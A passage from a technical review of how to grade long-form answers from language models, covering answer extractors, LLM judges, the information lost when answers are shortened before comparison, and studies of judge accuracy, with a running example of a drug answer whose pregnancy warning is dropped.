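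Developers try to prevent such errors by combining rules. *SLMJury* (2026) tries the most reliable patterns first and searches for multiple-choice letters from the end of the response, so that the final choice overrides earlier ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses 12 patterns and discards matches with words such as "not" or "wrong", because "the correct answer is not B" would otherwise count as B. On the drug question, such a filter would discard the reference itself. The paper says extraction errors are still common but argues that false positives and false negatives tend to cancel out in large evaluations, though that does not correct any single verdict.

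A high share of empty results is an obvious warning sign, as is a score that changes a lot under a slightly different rule. A wrong match is harder to notice because the output looks normal. To catch such errors, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) checked its looser mathematics matches by hand and found none.

### A trained extractor

*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the patterns with small language models trained to find the answer. Each model takes the question, the response, the type of answer and the range of possible answers, and returns one answer from that range or "[No valid answer]". The team trained the models on 26,900 labelled examples and tested them on 4,482 responses to new tasks. The table shows how often each method extracted the answer correctly. OpenCompass and LM Eval Harness are widely used evaluation programs that use patterns.

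| Method | Letter options | Short text options | Category labels | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | 77.5% | – | – | 68.1% | 74.4% |
| LM Eval Harness | 65.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% | 20.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 as extractor | 65.8% | 80.5% | 67.1% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Smallest xFinder (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |

OpenCompass's overall figure covers only two types of answer, but xFinder was well ahead on both. The prompts for these responses did not require a standard closing phrase, which made answers harder to extract with patterns. On an easier test set, where the prompts did require one, LM Eval Harness extracted 81.1% of answers correctly.

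A wrong extraction can still lead to the right verdict. If the reference answer is C, the response gives B and the program extracts A, the response is correctly marked wrong. LM Eval Harness gave the right verdict on 85.9% of responses but extracted only 67.8% of answers correctly, so at least 18% of its verdicts were right despite a wrong extraction. An evaluator who checks only the verdicts will underestimate the extraction errors.

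Yu and colleagues recommend xFinder for questions with definite answers. It is a poor fit for explanations because it needs a range of possible answers, which an open question does not have. They also define a response as having no valid answer if it contains several candidate answers and no reasoning that leads to a final one. Many long-form answers would fall into that category because they make more than one point.

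### A reading-comprehension model

A long answer with several points can be shortened once for each point. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, did this for ambiguous questions such as "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", which has two correct answers because the ruler changed that year. For each reading of a question, the set supplies a narrower question and its short answer. The team's score, Disambig-F1, works as follows:

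1. A program gives a reading-comprehension model the long answer and one of the narrower questions.
2. The model picks out the phrase in the long answer that best answers the question.
3. The program calculates token F1 between this phrase and the expected short answer.
4. It repeats this for each narrower question and averages the results. The overall score is the average across all the ambiguous questions.

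If the phrase is right for one French ruler and shares no words with the expected answer for the other, the score for that question is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

The reading model often misses answers that are in the text. Human-written long answers contained 98.4% of the expected short answers word for word, but their Disambig-F1 was only 77.4 out of 100. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that this is likely because the model was trained on a different kind of text and because answers to the other narrower questions interfered. An evaluator can detect this problem by scoring answers already known to be good.

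The errors mattered little when the team compared whole systems. Across six sets of answers to 45 questions, four from systems and two from people, average Disambig-F1 had a correlation of 0.994 with the share of narrower questions that human judges could answer from the text. On individual answers from newer models, Xian and colleagues found that Disambig-F1 had a correlation of 0.23 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for searching for the short answers, and that its correlation ranged from −0.09 to 0.59 by model. Disambig-F1 is therefore much better supported for ranking systems than for judging a single pair of answers.

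Disambig-F1 also measures only whether the expected information is present, so a false extra claim doesn't lower the score unless it causes the reading model to extract the wrong answer. Even when the extraction is correct, a weak scorer can give a high score to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose the narrower question is whether to take the drug during pregnancy, and the model correctly extracts "should be taken during pregnancy" from the reversed answer. Its token F1 against "should not be taken during pregnancy" is 10/11, or 0.91.

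To use this method on other long answers, someone has to write the narrower questions for each reference.

### An LLM that extracts the answer and then judges it

An LLM judge can do the shortening and the comparison in one step. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the question, the full response and the reference answer. They instructed the judge to write out the final answer from the response, repeat the reference, explain whether the two are equivalent and then answer yes or no. The prompt allows a more precise or wordier answer as long as the extra details are correct.

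The prompt from Alizadeh and colleagues closely follows the wording of the judging prompt in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but omits the rule that the judge should write "None" if the response has no exact final answer. Without that rule, the prompt doesn't specify what the judge should extract from such a response. The general method is in current use. *AgentFugue* (2026), for example, follows the official procedure for BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. In that procedure, an LLM judge compares the extracted answer with the reference.

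These prompts suit responses that reason at length towards a short, definite answer, but they are harder to apply to an explanation. For the drug question, the judge might extract "it lowers blood pressure in most adults" and leave out the pregnancy warning. The judge does output the text it extracts, so an evaluator can compare that text with the response. Signs of failure include missing conditions and wording closer to the reference than to the response.

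Extraction is easier to check when it is done in a separate LLM call. *LogicSkills* (2026) tested its extractor on 100 responses to formal logic problems. GPT-4o judged whether each extracted answer matched the one in the response, not whether it was correct, and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others and found one clear error and one ambiguous case, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 98–99%. In the clear error, the extractor missed a revision to part of the answer midway through the response. No person reviewed the other 85 cases, so the accuracy figure depends partly on GPT-4o's judgment.

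*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge the full response without first extracting the answer. On new question sets, the smallest model gave the right verdict 95.5% of the time, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o and 78.2% for OpenCompass, the best of the pattern-based programs. Extraction is therefore not always necessary, at least for questions with objective answers. However, a verdict alone does not show which part of the response the model treated as the answer.

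### A free summary

A language model can also summarise the full answer in one or two newly written sentences, preferably with the question included in its input. This suits explanations in which no single phrase contains the whole answer.

A summary can misstate the answer as well as leave things out. *ASQA* includes an example from a 2022 system that wrote answers from retrieved passages. According to the passages, Rick Kriseman beat Rick Baker in the 2017 election for mayor of St. Petersburg, Florida. The system's answer said that Baker had won, and then that Kriseman had defeated him. Current models are much stronger, but in Mohammadi's pilot they still dropped hedges such as "most".

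A program can flag names and numbers in the summary that are not in the original. Omissions are harder to find because the summary may read well and contain nothing false. "The drug lowers blood pressure in most adults" accurately summarizes the first half of both the drug reference and its reversal. If the shortener produces that sentence for both answers, even a perfect scorer will return a false match.

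### Choices an evaluator has to make

The shortener should receive the question along with the answer, because the question determines which parts of the answer are relevant. *HLE-Verified* (2026) gives its extractor only the response, but this works because the responses are mathematical solutions with a boxed final answer. For less predictable answers, *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) has its judge first state what the question asks for and then compare the two answers only on that. A shortener that has the question may answer it instead of reporting the response. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) guards against this by telling its extractor not to fill in missing answers or correct the reasoning.

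Showing the shortener the reference is riskier. If the reference date for *Pride and Prejudice* is 1813 and a candidate answers, "Many people say 1813, but it was 1811," the shortener might pick out 1813 because it matches the reference. Both of the extract-then-judge prompts above carry this risk. So does the prompt in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which has the judge find the final answer in a full response before comparing it with the reference. The reference can show how much detail is needed, such as a year or a full date, but the evaluator can specify that in the instructions instead. Separate calls for shortening and comparison cost more, but they keep the reference out of the first step and let the evaluator correct a faulty reference later without shortening every answer again.

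If the reference is already a short phrase, only the candidate needs shortening. When both answers are long, the same shortener should process each one separately, with the same instructions. Otherwise a difference in length or style may look like a difference in meaning. But shortening both answers gives two chances to lose a point. If each short version independently keeps a given point 90% of the time, both will keep it in 81% of pairs and exactly one will keep it in 18%. Those 18% could become false mismatches. In the remaining 1%, both lose the point, so a disagreement about it would go unnoticed.

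The length limit should depend on the question. A date needs only a few words, but the drug answer needs room for two points: "Lowers blood pressure in most adults; should not be taken during pregnancy." A five-word limit would force the shortener to drop one. Every candidate answering the same question should have the same limit. The shortened answer also has to suit the scorer, and BEM, for example, was trained on short phrases.

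Evaluators differ in how they handle responses with no single answer to extract. *SLMJury* and *Promptception* (2025) count a failed extraction as incorrect. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) leaves such cases out of its accuracy figures and reports how often extraction succeeded. If 60 of 100 responses are right, 20 are wrong and 20 have no extractable answer, accuracy is 60% when failed extractions count as incorrect and 75% when they are left out.

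Neither rule works well if it treats every empty result alike, because a refusal is different from an answer with three good points that the shortener could not reduce to one. *HLE-Verified* keeps multiple answers, separated by commas. Declining to answer can also be correct, and *MMEnterprise-Bench* counts it as a match when the reference answer is that the records do not settle the question.

The shortener should be told explicitly to keep hedges and conditions, since a request for the "final answer" encourages it to drop them. Keeping every "perhaps" would defeat the purpose of shortening, so the instruction should cover words that change what the reader would believe or do, such as "not", "most", "unless" and "during pregnancy". When comparing answers, the judge in *MMEnterprise-Bench* similarly ignores missing secondary explanation but penalises missing qualifiers that the question requires.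 The shortener may still drop such words despite the instruction, so someone has to check the output.

### A specification for shortening

For long-form answers, a defensible procedure would be:

1. Save the full answer, and note whether an output limit cut it off.
2. Give the shortener the question and one answer, without the reference or any other candidate.
3. Tell it to identify what the question asks for, then list every point in the answer that responds to it, using the original wording where possible.
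4. Tell it to keep negations, quantities, conditions and any hedges that affect the meaning, and not to solve the question, correct errors or add information.
5. Set one length limit per question. If the relevant points do not fit, the shortener should report this so that the evaluator can compare the full answers instead.
6. Use separate labels for refusals, cut-off answers and answers that do not fit, and report how often each occurs.
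7. Shorten a long reference in the same way, but leave a short one alone.
8. Use the same shortener for every system under test and record its version. If it changes, rerun it on all the saved answers that the change affects, as *SEPAL* (2026) did after correcting a rule for yes/no questions.
9. Have a person compare a sample of the short versions with the originals, without seeing the reference or the verdict, and report the error rate.

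## What is lost when answers are shortened

If a shortener cuts both the reference answer about the drug and its reversal to "it lowers blood pressure in most adults", any scorer that receives only the short versions compares two identical sentences.

A better scorer cannot recover a difference that shortening removed. Suppose the reference R and the reversal V have the same short version. If R is scored against a copy of itself and then against V, the first pair is equivalent and the second is not, but the scorer receives the same two short texts both times. It has to give both pairs the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. This applies to BEM, to an LLM judge and to a careful person.

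Shortening can also make two answers with the same meaning differ, for example by keeping only the blood pressure claim from the reference and only the pregnancy warning from a correct paraphrase.

### Two illustrative calculations

In an invented example, a consistency check compares 100 pairs of answers. Sixty are equivalent, 25 differ in their main claim, and 15 share a main claim but differ in a condition. The shortener keeps only the main claim, and the scorer judges the shortened answers correctly. It rejects the 25 pairs with different main claims and accepts the other 75, one in five of which is a false match. The evaluator therefore reports 75% consistency when the true figure is 60%. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the excess equals the share of pairs that differ only in what the shortener drops.

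Shortening can cause false mismatches. Suppose two equivalent answers explain why cities plant street trees, and both give the same k reasons with equal weight. If the shortener keeps one reason from each answer at random, the chance that it keeps the same reason from both is 1/k. The shortened answers therefore agree half the time with two reasons, a third of the time with three, and a fifth of the time with five.

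Keeping more reasons does not necessarily make agreement more likely. If the shortener keeps m of the k reasons and the scorer requires the same set in both answers, the chance of agreement is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m reasons from k. With four reasons, that is 1/4 if the shortener keeps one, 1/6 if it keeps two, 1/4 if it keeps three, and 1 if it keeps all four.

Real shorteners don't choose what to keep at random. One that tends to keep the first reason will do well only when both answers list their reasons in the same order. Removing randomness from the shortener doesn't solve the problem either, because two differently worded answers are still different inputs and can be shortened differently.

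The two kinds of error can also offset each other. Suppose that, in the 75 of the 100 pairs with a shared main claim, each answer contains one condition. The shortener keeps each condition only 10% of the time, independently, and the scorer treats a condition found in only one short version as a difference. In 18% of the 60 equivalent pairs, the shortener keeps exactly one condition, producing about 11 false mismatches. In 81% of the 15 pairs that differ in a condition, it drops both conditions, producing about 12 false matches. The evaluator reports 61% consistency, close to the true 60%, even though about 23 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If the shortener instead kept each condition 90% of the time, the reported figure would be 49%.

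### How often a short version can replace the answer

Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023), in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, were the first to study summarizing long-form answers. They took 1,134 answers, mostly from ELI5, and asked three crowd workers per answer to pick the smallest set of sentences that covered its main content. On average, a worker kept 1.6 of 6.2 sentences. Agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53), so people given the same answer and instructions will often keep different sentences.

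The team then tested four kinds of summary on 175 of the answers. Raters first saw only the question and the summary, and judged whether the summary was fluent and whether it answered the question adequately. They then saw the long answer and judged whether the summary was faithful, meaning that it captured the long answer's main idea.

| Kind of summary | Fluent | Adequate | Faithful | All three |
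|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences picked by people | 85.5% | 61.0% | 84.0% | 60.1% |
| The same sentences, edited to stand alone | 88.6% | 66.5% | 84.4% | 67.0% |
| Pegasus, a model trained to summarize news | 89.7% | 62.5% | 83.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-3 | 94.1% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 67.0% |

(For Pegasus, the last figure is higher than the one for adequacy alone. This is possible only if the two count different things, probably majority verdicts in one case and single ratings in the other.)

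Raters called even the long answers adequate only about 82% of the time, so shortening accounts for 14 to 21 percentage points of the shortfall. Sentences picked by people did no better than the machine summaries, so weak models are not the whole explanation. One reason for the loss is that a sentence can depend on its neighbours. In an explanation of car sickness, the key sentence began "When these parts send conflicting information", but the parts were named in the sentence before. An automatic editor replaced "these parts" with "the eyes, ears, and muscles". In the 63 answers the editor changed, the share of adequate ratings rose from 56.6% to 70.4%.

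Of the 168 long answers that most raters found adequate, 160 (95%) had at least one summary that was fluent, adequate and faithful. Most such answers can therefore be shortened well, but an evaluator who uses only one shortener is limited to its success rate, which was 60–67% here. To reach 95%, the evaluator would have to make several summaries of each answer and know which one to keep.

Potluri and colleagues examined 60 fluent summaries that were inadequate even though the long answers were adequate. About 60% of them needed a few more sentences, often because the answer gave several reasons and the summary included only one, as in the calculation with k reasons. In about 25%, the answer explained something too complex to condense without heavy rewriting, such as why a US president with large majorities in Congress could not pass the laws he wanted. Only about 10% contained errors made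 in summarizing, such as an invented fact or an unclear "it". A check for false statements would therefore have missed most of the failures.

The instructions to raters include an example of a lost hedge, in an answer about how animals sense an approaching earthquake. The short answer copies the first two sentences of the long one: animals feel an early wave seconds before people do, and some are believed to detect earthquakes hours or days ahead. It omits the caveat in the next sentence that nobody knows whether the second claim is plausible, because controlled studies are nearly impossible. The instructions label the short answer unfaithful, even though every word in it comes from the long one. If another long answer presented advance detection as established, the two might be indistinguishable after shortening.

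The faithfulness scores may also be too high for an evaluator's purposes. Raters judged whether a summary captured the *main idea*, and a summary can do that while omitting the conditions stated in the original answer.

### Qualifiers in newer summaries

GPT-3 is long out of date, but later models also drop qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broadened if it did any of the following:

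- dropped a limit on whom the result applied to
- moved a finding from the past tense to the present
- turned a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a conclusion of this broad kind. The share was 46–93% in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, depending on the model and the prompt. It was 24–40% in summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

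In one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". This summary omits the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and it adds "safe", which was not part of the abstract's conclusion.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common in most cases. DeepSeek's share of broad conclusions rose from 46% with a plain request to 87% with the warning, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. The warning asked only for accuracy in general, so the experiment does not show what happens when a prompt names the words to keep, such as "most" and "unless".

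These percentages overstate the damage to answer comparison, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" rarely affects what someone learns from an answer. Dropping quantities matters more. "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults" is a natural short form of claims about some adults, most adults and all adults, so shortening can make three different answers identical.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters ranked summaries written by people above those of each model in 66–90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, even though they were shorter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence. The source documents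 were much longer and harder to condense than a typical answer, so the gap may be smaller for answers. But these two models wrote more coherent summaries that were less informative and faithful, which is a reason not to judge a shortener by how well its output reads.

### When models write short answers themselves

Asking a model to be brief produces a new answer rather than shortening an existing one, but it does show what current models leave out when space is limited. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models questions about 100 everyday decisions. Each question had two or three critical items, defined as information that would change the decision or protect the user. In one condition, the model's notes about the user included the line "Prefers short, simple answers". An item counted as missing only if two LLM judges both marked it absent. The table shows how many answers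 lacked at least one critical item.

| Model | No stated preference | Prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the deficient short answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Across several kinds of notes about the user, answers written with the notes lacked a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without them. The difference fell to 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length, so length explained most of the loss.

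Short answers did not always leave something out. One user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Without the preference, Gemini wrote 333 words and opened with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage. With the preference, it wrote 23 words but still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. The short answer did not mention carbon monoxide, and the two judges disagreed about whether it conveyed the warning.

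Listing the important points first helped. In a harder condition, where the notes also described the user as anxious and the user asked for a simple answer, Gemini left out a critical item 68% of the time. An instruction never to omit anything that could change the decision reduced this to 58%. When the model first listed the must-know points, without seeing the notes about the user, and then had to include them, the figure fell to 44%. For DeepSeek, the corresponding figures were 47%, 31% and 19%. This supports having a shortener list the relevant points first, though no model returned to its original level. (A model wrote the scenarios, and no subject experts checked them.)

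A second test of brief answers is harder to interpret. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method for making models less wordy. An automatic judge marked 22.9% of the brief answers as missing requested information, compared with 12.6% of ordinary ones. But its verdicts agreed only weakly with manual checks (kappa of 0.26), and the manual check of 24 brief answers found none incomplete, so the difference may come largely from the judge's errors.

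A short answer can also contradict the long one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* reports a test of 16 open models on 3,000 facts about 600 topics. Each model answered five related questions separately, in one sentence each, and then all together in one longer response. An LLM judge marked every fact right or wrong in both formats.

For nearly every model, the marks for the short and long answers agreed on 73–78% of the facts. The other 22–27% were marked right in one format and wrong in the other, usually right in the short one. Errors by the judge could account for some of these mismatches. It agreed with a person on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors were independent, they would produce mismatched marks for about 12% of facts even if the formats never truly differed, which leaves a good part of the mismatches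 unexplained.

Agreement here means that both answers were right or both were wrong, so two different wrong dates count as agreement. The paper also gives a signed score, which is the share of facts that were right in both formats minus the share that were wrong in both. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so much of the agreement came from facts that were wrong in both formats. If the marks agree on 75% of facts, a signed score of −0.01 means that 37% were right both times and 38% were wrong both times. At −0.51, the shares are 12% and 63%.

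Accuracy in the long responses also fell with each question, from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth. An evaluator who requests short answers separately instead of one long response would miss that decline. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

### Listing what is missing

The share of content an answer loses can differ widely from the share of length it loses. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested three models that had to answer without bullet points. Their responses kept 89% of the original length but, according to GPT-4o, only 58% of the original claims. These were new responses, so other claims may have replaced some of the missing ones, which would be no better for comparing answers.

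ROUGE and BERTScore are not reliable checks either. Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, trained a small medical model to stop sooner, using three levels of pressure:

| Training | Mean length in tokens | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256.0 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 40.8% |
| Light pressure | 69.7 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 44.0% |
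| Moderate pressure | 66.2 | 0.154 | 0.117 | 31.9% |
| Strong pressure | 65.2 | 0.152 | 0.113 | 4.6% |

Light pressure removed almost three quarters of the length and slightly improved accuracy. Under strong pressure accuracy collapsed, while the other measures barely changed. The paper takes the steady ROUGE and BERTScore values as a sign that the model cut only padding. This is weak evidence, because both scores were low to begin with and neither changes much when a "not" is missing. Accuracy was also measured on a separate set of questions, where most responses under strong pressure were only one or two tokens long. The lengths and similarity scores from the first set did not predict these very short responses or the drop in accuracy.

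A more informative method is to write down what the short version no longer contains. Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *INFOLOSSQA*, did this with questions and answers. Their texts were 104 abstracts of medical trials, which GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. Annotators with training in linguistics worked as follows:

1. Compare the two texts and mark a passage in the original whose content is missing from the new version.
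2. Write a question that someone who had read only the new version might naturally ask.
3. Answer it in plain language from the original.
4. If the new version covers the point vaguely, mark the vague words and label the loss an oversimplification. If it does not mention the point at all, label the loss a deletion.

One abstract reported that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm. In the plain version this became "arm function", an oversimplification. The abstract also covered single and repeated sessions, and the plain version mentioned neither, which is a deletion.

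For the shortened drug answer, the method would produce the question "Can I take it during pregnancy?" The answer is no in the reference and yes in the reversal, so losing this detail could change a verdict. The method might also produce "How does it relax blood vessels?", but losing that detail would probably not matter for this patient. An evaluator can go through the questions for a sample of answers and count the losses that could change a verdict.

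Two annotators worked on each abstract, and the annotators wrote 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in total, even though the plain versions were only about 13% shorter than the originals. Oversimplifications made up 74.1% of the losses and deletions 25.9%, so a check for missing topics alone would overlook most losses. The most common questions asked how the researchers had done something (34.3%), what a term referred to (25.7%), or how much or how many (17.0%). Questions about causes and consequences made up 25.5% of deletions but only 4.6% of oversimplifications.

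The lists are incomplete and subjective. Annotators looked for losses that would matter to a patient, because listing every missing number would have been unmanageable. They agreed moderately on which sentences had lost something (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50) but seldom marked exactly the same words.

Models were not good at finding what was lost. When GPT-4 wrote the questions, 58.5% were about something the plain version lacked, 33.0% about something it covered vaguely, and 8.5% about something it still contained. GPT-4 fully identified only 28.1% of the losses people had found. A second method split the original into single facts and used an entailment model to test whether the plain version supported each one. It found 42.9% of the human-identified losses at least in part, but it also wrote 16.5 questions per abstract, compared with 9.6 from the two annotators together. Current models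 would probably do better, but an evaluator who relies on one to find what a shortener dropped should first check its list against a person's.

### The case for shortening

Much of a long answer is not needed for comparison. Potluri and colleagues cite work by Xu, Li and Choi on sentence roles as evidence that up to 40% of the sentences in long-form answers are not needed to answer the question. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports a similar analysis of 500 responses from ten language models. About 18% of the content was irrelevant and another 5% was conversational filler, and a shortener can safely remove both. A further 21% was additional information and 11.5% was explanation. Whether those can be removed depends on the question, and a wrong guess can do serious harm, as in the case of the pregnancy warning.

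Irrelevant content can also mislead a scorer. Suppose that in the 100 invented pairs, a scorer given the full answers detects every real difference but rejects 20 of the 60 equivalent pairs because their background details differ. It makes 20 errors and gives a consistency of 40%. The shortener that keeps only the main claim causes 15 errors, but all of them are false matches between answers that state different conditions. Someone checking medical answers might prefer the 20 false mismatches, which a person could review and correct.

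Some scorers have a length limit, and summarizing a text that exceeds it may be better than cutting off the end. In *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring*, Hua, Jiao and Wang (2025) graded student essays with models limited to 512 tokens, using GPT-5 to condense only the longer essays. For a RoBERTa model trained on these texts, agreement with human graders was 0.84, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. An earlier study that cut the essays off at the limit had reported 0.76 for RoBERTa. The gain for BERT was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79.

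This supports summarizing over truncation, but not over comparing full answers. Losing a single condition may change whether two answers are equivalent, but an essay's grade also depends on its overall quality, which can remain much the same. The summaries were also fairly long, with a limit of 512 tokens, whereas BEM's training answers were a few words each. Even so, Hua and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three summarizers, had compressed the essays too far, because its results were weaker.

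## Comparing long answers without shortening them

Scoring both answers in full keeps the pregnancy warning in the input, though the scorer may still miss it. An evaluator can give the full texts to an LLM judge, test whether each text entails the other, or split both into individual facts and match those.

### Asking an LLM judge

Evaluators often use the name answer matching for grading in which an LLM judge compares a candidate with a reference. For long answers, a workable procedure is:

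1. Give the judge the question and both full answers, and label the reference.
2. Ask it to list the points in the reference that answer the question, and to mark each as stated, missing or contradicted in the candidate.
3. Ask it to list what the candidate adds, and to mark each addition as harmless, misleading or in conflict with the reference.
4. Tell it which of these findings should fail the candidate.
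5. Ask for the verdict last, in a fixed format.

Steps 2 and 3 target the most common errors that Fan and colleagues found in two judges' output on long answers. The judges often failed to pick out the key points or to penalise irrelevant or false details.

Published prompts handle step 4 differently. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses examples. For a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, it marks "Malia" incorrect because it is incomplete, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect because it includes an extra name. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details that do not change or contradict the answer, but fails a response that offers several answers without choosing one. The rule against several answers works for a question with one correct name, but it would have to be dropped for a question like why cities plant street trees,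 where a list of several reasons is a good answer.

For explanations, the examples in the prompt should show the hard cases. A prompt for the drug question could include one answer without the pregnancy warning, one that correctly adds dizziness, and one that changes "most adults" to "all adults", each with the verdict the evaluator wants.

Scoring answers only for consistency risks overlooking omissions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for an answer that contradicts the reference, to 5, for one that is fully consistent with it. An answer about a drug that leaves out the warning contradicts nothing, so a judge could reasonably give it a high score.

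### Yes or no, a score, or a type of error

A graded score seems to carry more information than a yes or no, but its meaning depends on the rubric and the cut-off. *SAGE-QA* shows how much. GPT-6 Luna judged short answers that did not match any reference exactly, using two rubrics. One compared the answer with the references, without the question. The other left out the references and asked whether the source passage supported the answer and whether the answer was complete. With a cut-off of 0.95, these are the shares that the judge accepted:

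| Answers from | Same meaning as a reference | Supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (888 answers) | 35.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (599 answers) | 41.2% | 94.0% |

The rubrics measure different things, so both sets of verdicts could be right despite the gap. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim like "an LLM judge accepted 95% of the answers" unless the evaluator also publishes the rubric.

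The cut-off matters nearly as much. Under the first rubric, about half the scores fell between 0.80 and 0.94, the band for answers with a meaningful omission or addition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.80 would raise acceptance to 91.0% for Claude's answers and 87.1% for Gemini's, so Claude's would have the higher rate instead of the lower. *SAGE-QA* did not establish which verdicts were right.

Asking the judge to name the type of difference avoids this problem, because the evaluator can decide afterwards which types should pass. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, define eight types. The last column applies them to the drug question, with some invented answers:

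| Type | Definition | Drug answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical in meaning to the reference | The reference repeated |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | The paraphrase |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | "Take it once a day, with food" |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with accurate additions | Dizziness added |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | Warning left out |
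| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | "It also cures diabetes" added |
| Invalid | Incorrect | "It is an antibiotic" |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | The reversal |

The table ranks answer types from best to worst by correctness, not by equivalence to the reference, and the first three types are roughly equal. An alternative-correct answer ranks at the top even though it may have nothing in common with the reference, in which case a consistency check would have to fail it. The table also ranks any partial answer above one with a false addition, which is questionable when the missing part is a safety warning. Yotkova and colleagues expect evaluators to adapt the order of neighbouring types to suit their purpose.

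Annotators labelled about 1,000 answers that GPT-4o gave to school and university questions when prompted to be concise and not elaborate. They marked 213 as correct with valid additions and only 6 as correct with false ones. A judge that rejected every addition, true or false, would therefore have failed about a fifth of the answers, nearly all because of true additions.

The main drawback for long answers is that each answer gets only one label. If a candidate omits the pregnancy warning and adds a made-up cure for diabetes, it fits two labels, partial and overinclusive-invalid. For a paragraph, the judge should label each difference rather than the whole answer.

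### Accuracy on long answers

On one-sentence answers, an LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Judges do much worse at choosing between the long answers in *LFQA-E*. Fan and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over English and Chinese:

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
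| People | 79.9% |

ROUGE and BERTScore reached about 53% on the same test, so the judges' lead over them was modest. All four models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so current judges are probably more accurate. It is hard to guess how much more, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 5 points on this test but did slightly worse on an older set of expert preferences (68.9% against 70.0%).

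The model judges rarely recognised ties. Of the comparisons that people called equal, GPT-4o also called 9.2% equal in English and 14.6% in Chinese, the best result among seven models. Fan and colleagues describe the models as too cautious to declare two answers equal. Asking which answer is better is therefore a risky way to test equivalence, since the wording encourages the judge to find a difference. Asking directly whether the answers convey the same information may work better, but *LFQA-E* did not test that.

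The judges also disagreed with each other. On the English comparisons, Cohen's kappa was 0.425 between GPT-4o and o1-mini and only 0.055 between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, compared with about 0.65 between human annotators. A kappa of 0.055 is roughly what two judges would produce if each were right 62% of the time and their errors were unrelated. Under those assumptions, a majority vote of three such judges would be right about 68% of the time. Voting would help less with judges that share errors, as GPT-4o and o1-mini seem to.

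A smaller model was sometimes the better judge. Auto-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained for evaluation, scored 66.8% in English, ahead of GPT-4o's 61.7%, but only 51.9% in Chinese. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's English questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.6% to 68.6%, but it was tested on the same questions, so the gain may not carry over to other questions.

Settings can matter more than the choice of model. When Fan and colleagues removed the randomness from o1-mini's output, its accuracy on the Chinese comparisons fell from 58.9% to 5.8%. Guessing would score far higher, so many of its outputs were probably unusable. An evaluator should count failed outputs separately from wrong verdicts.

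### Order, length and spelling

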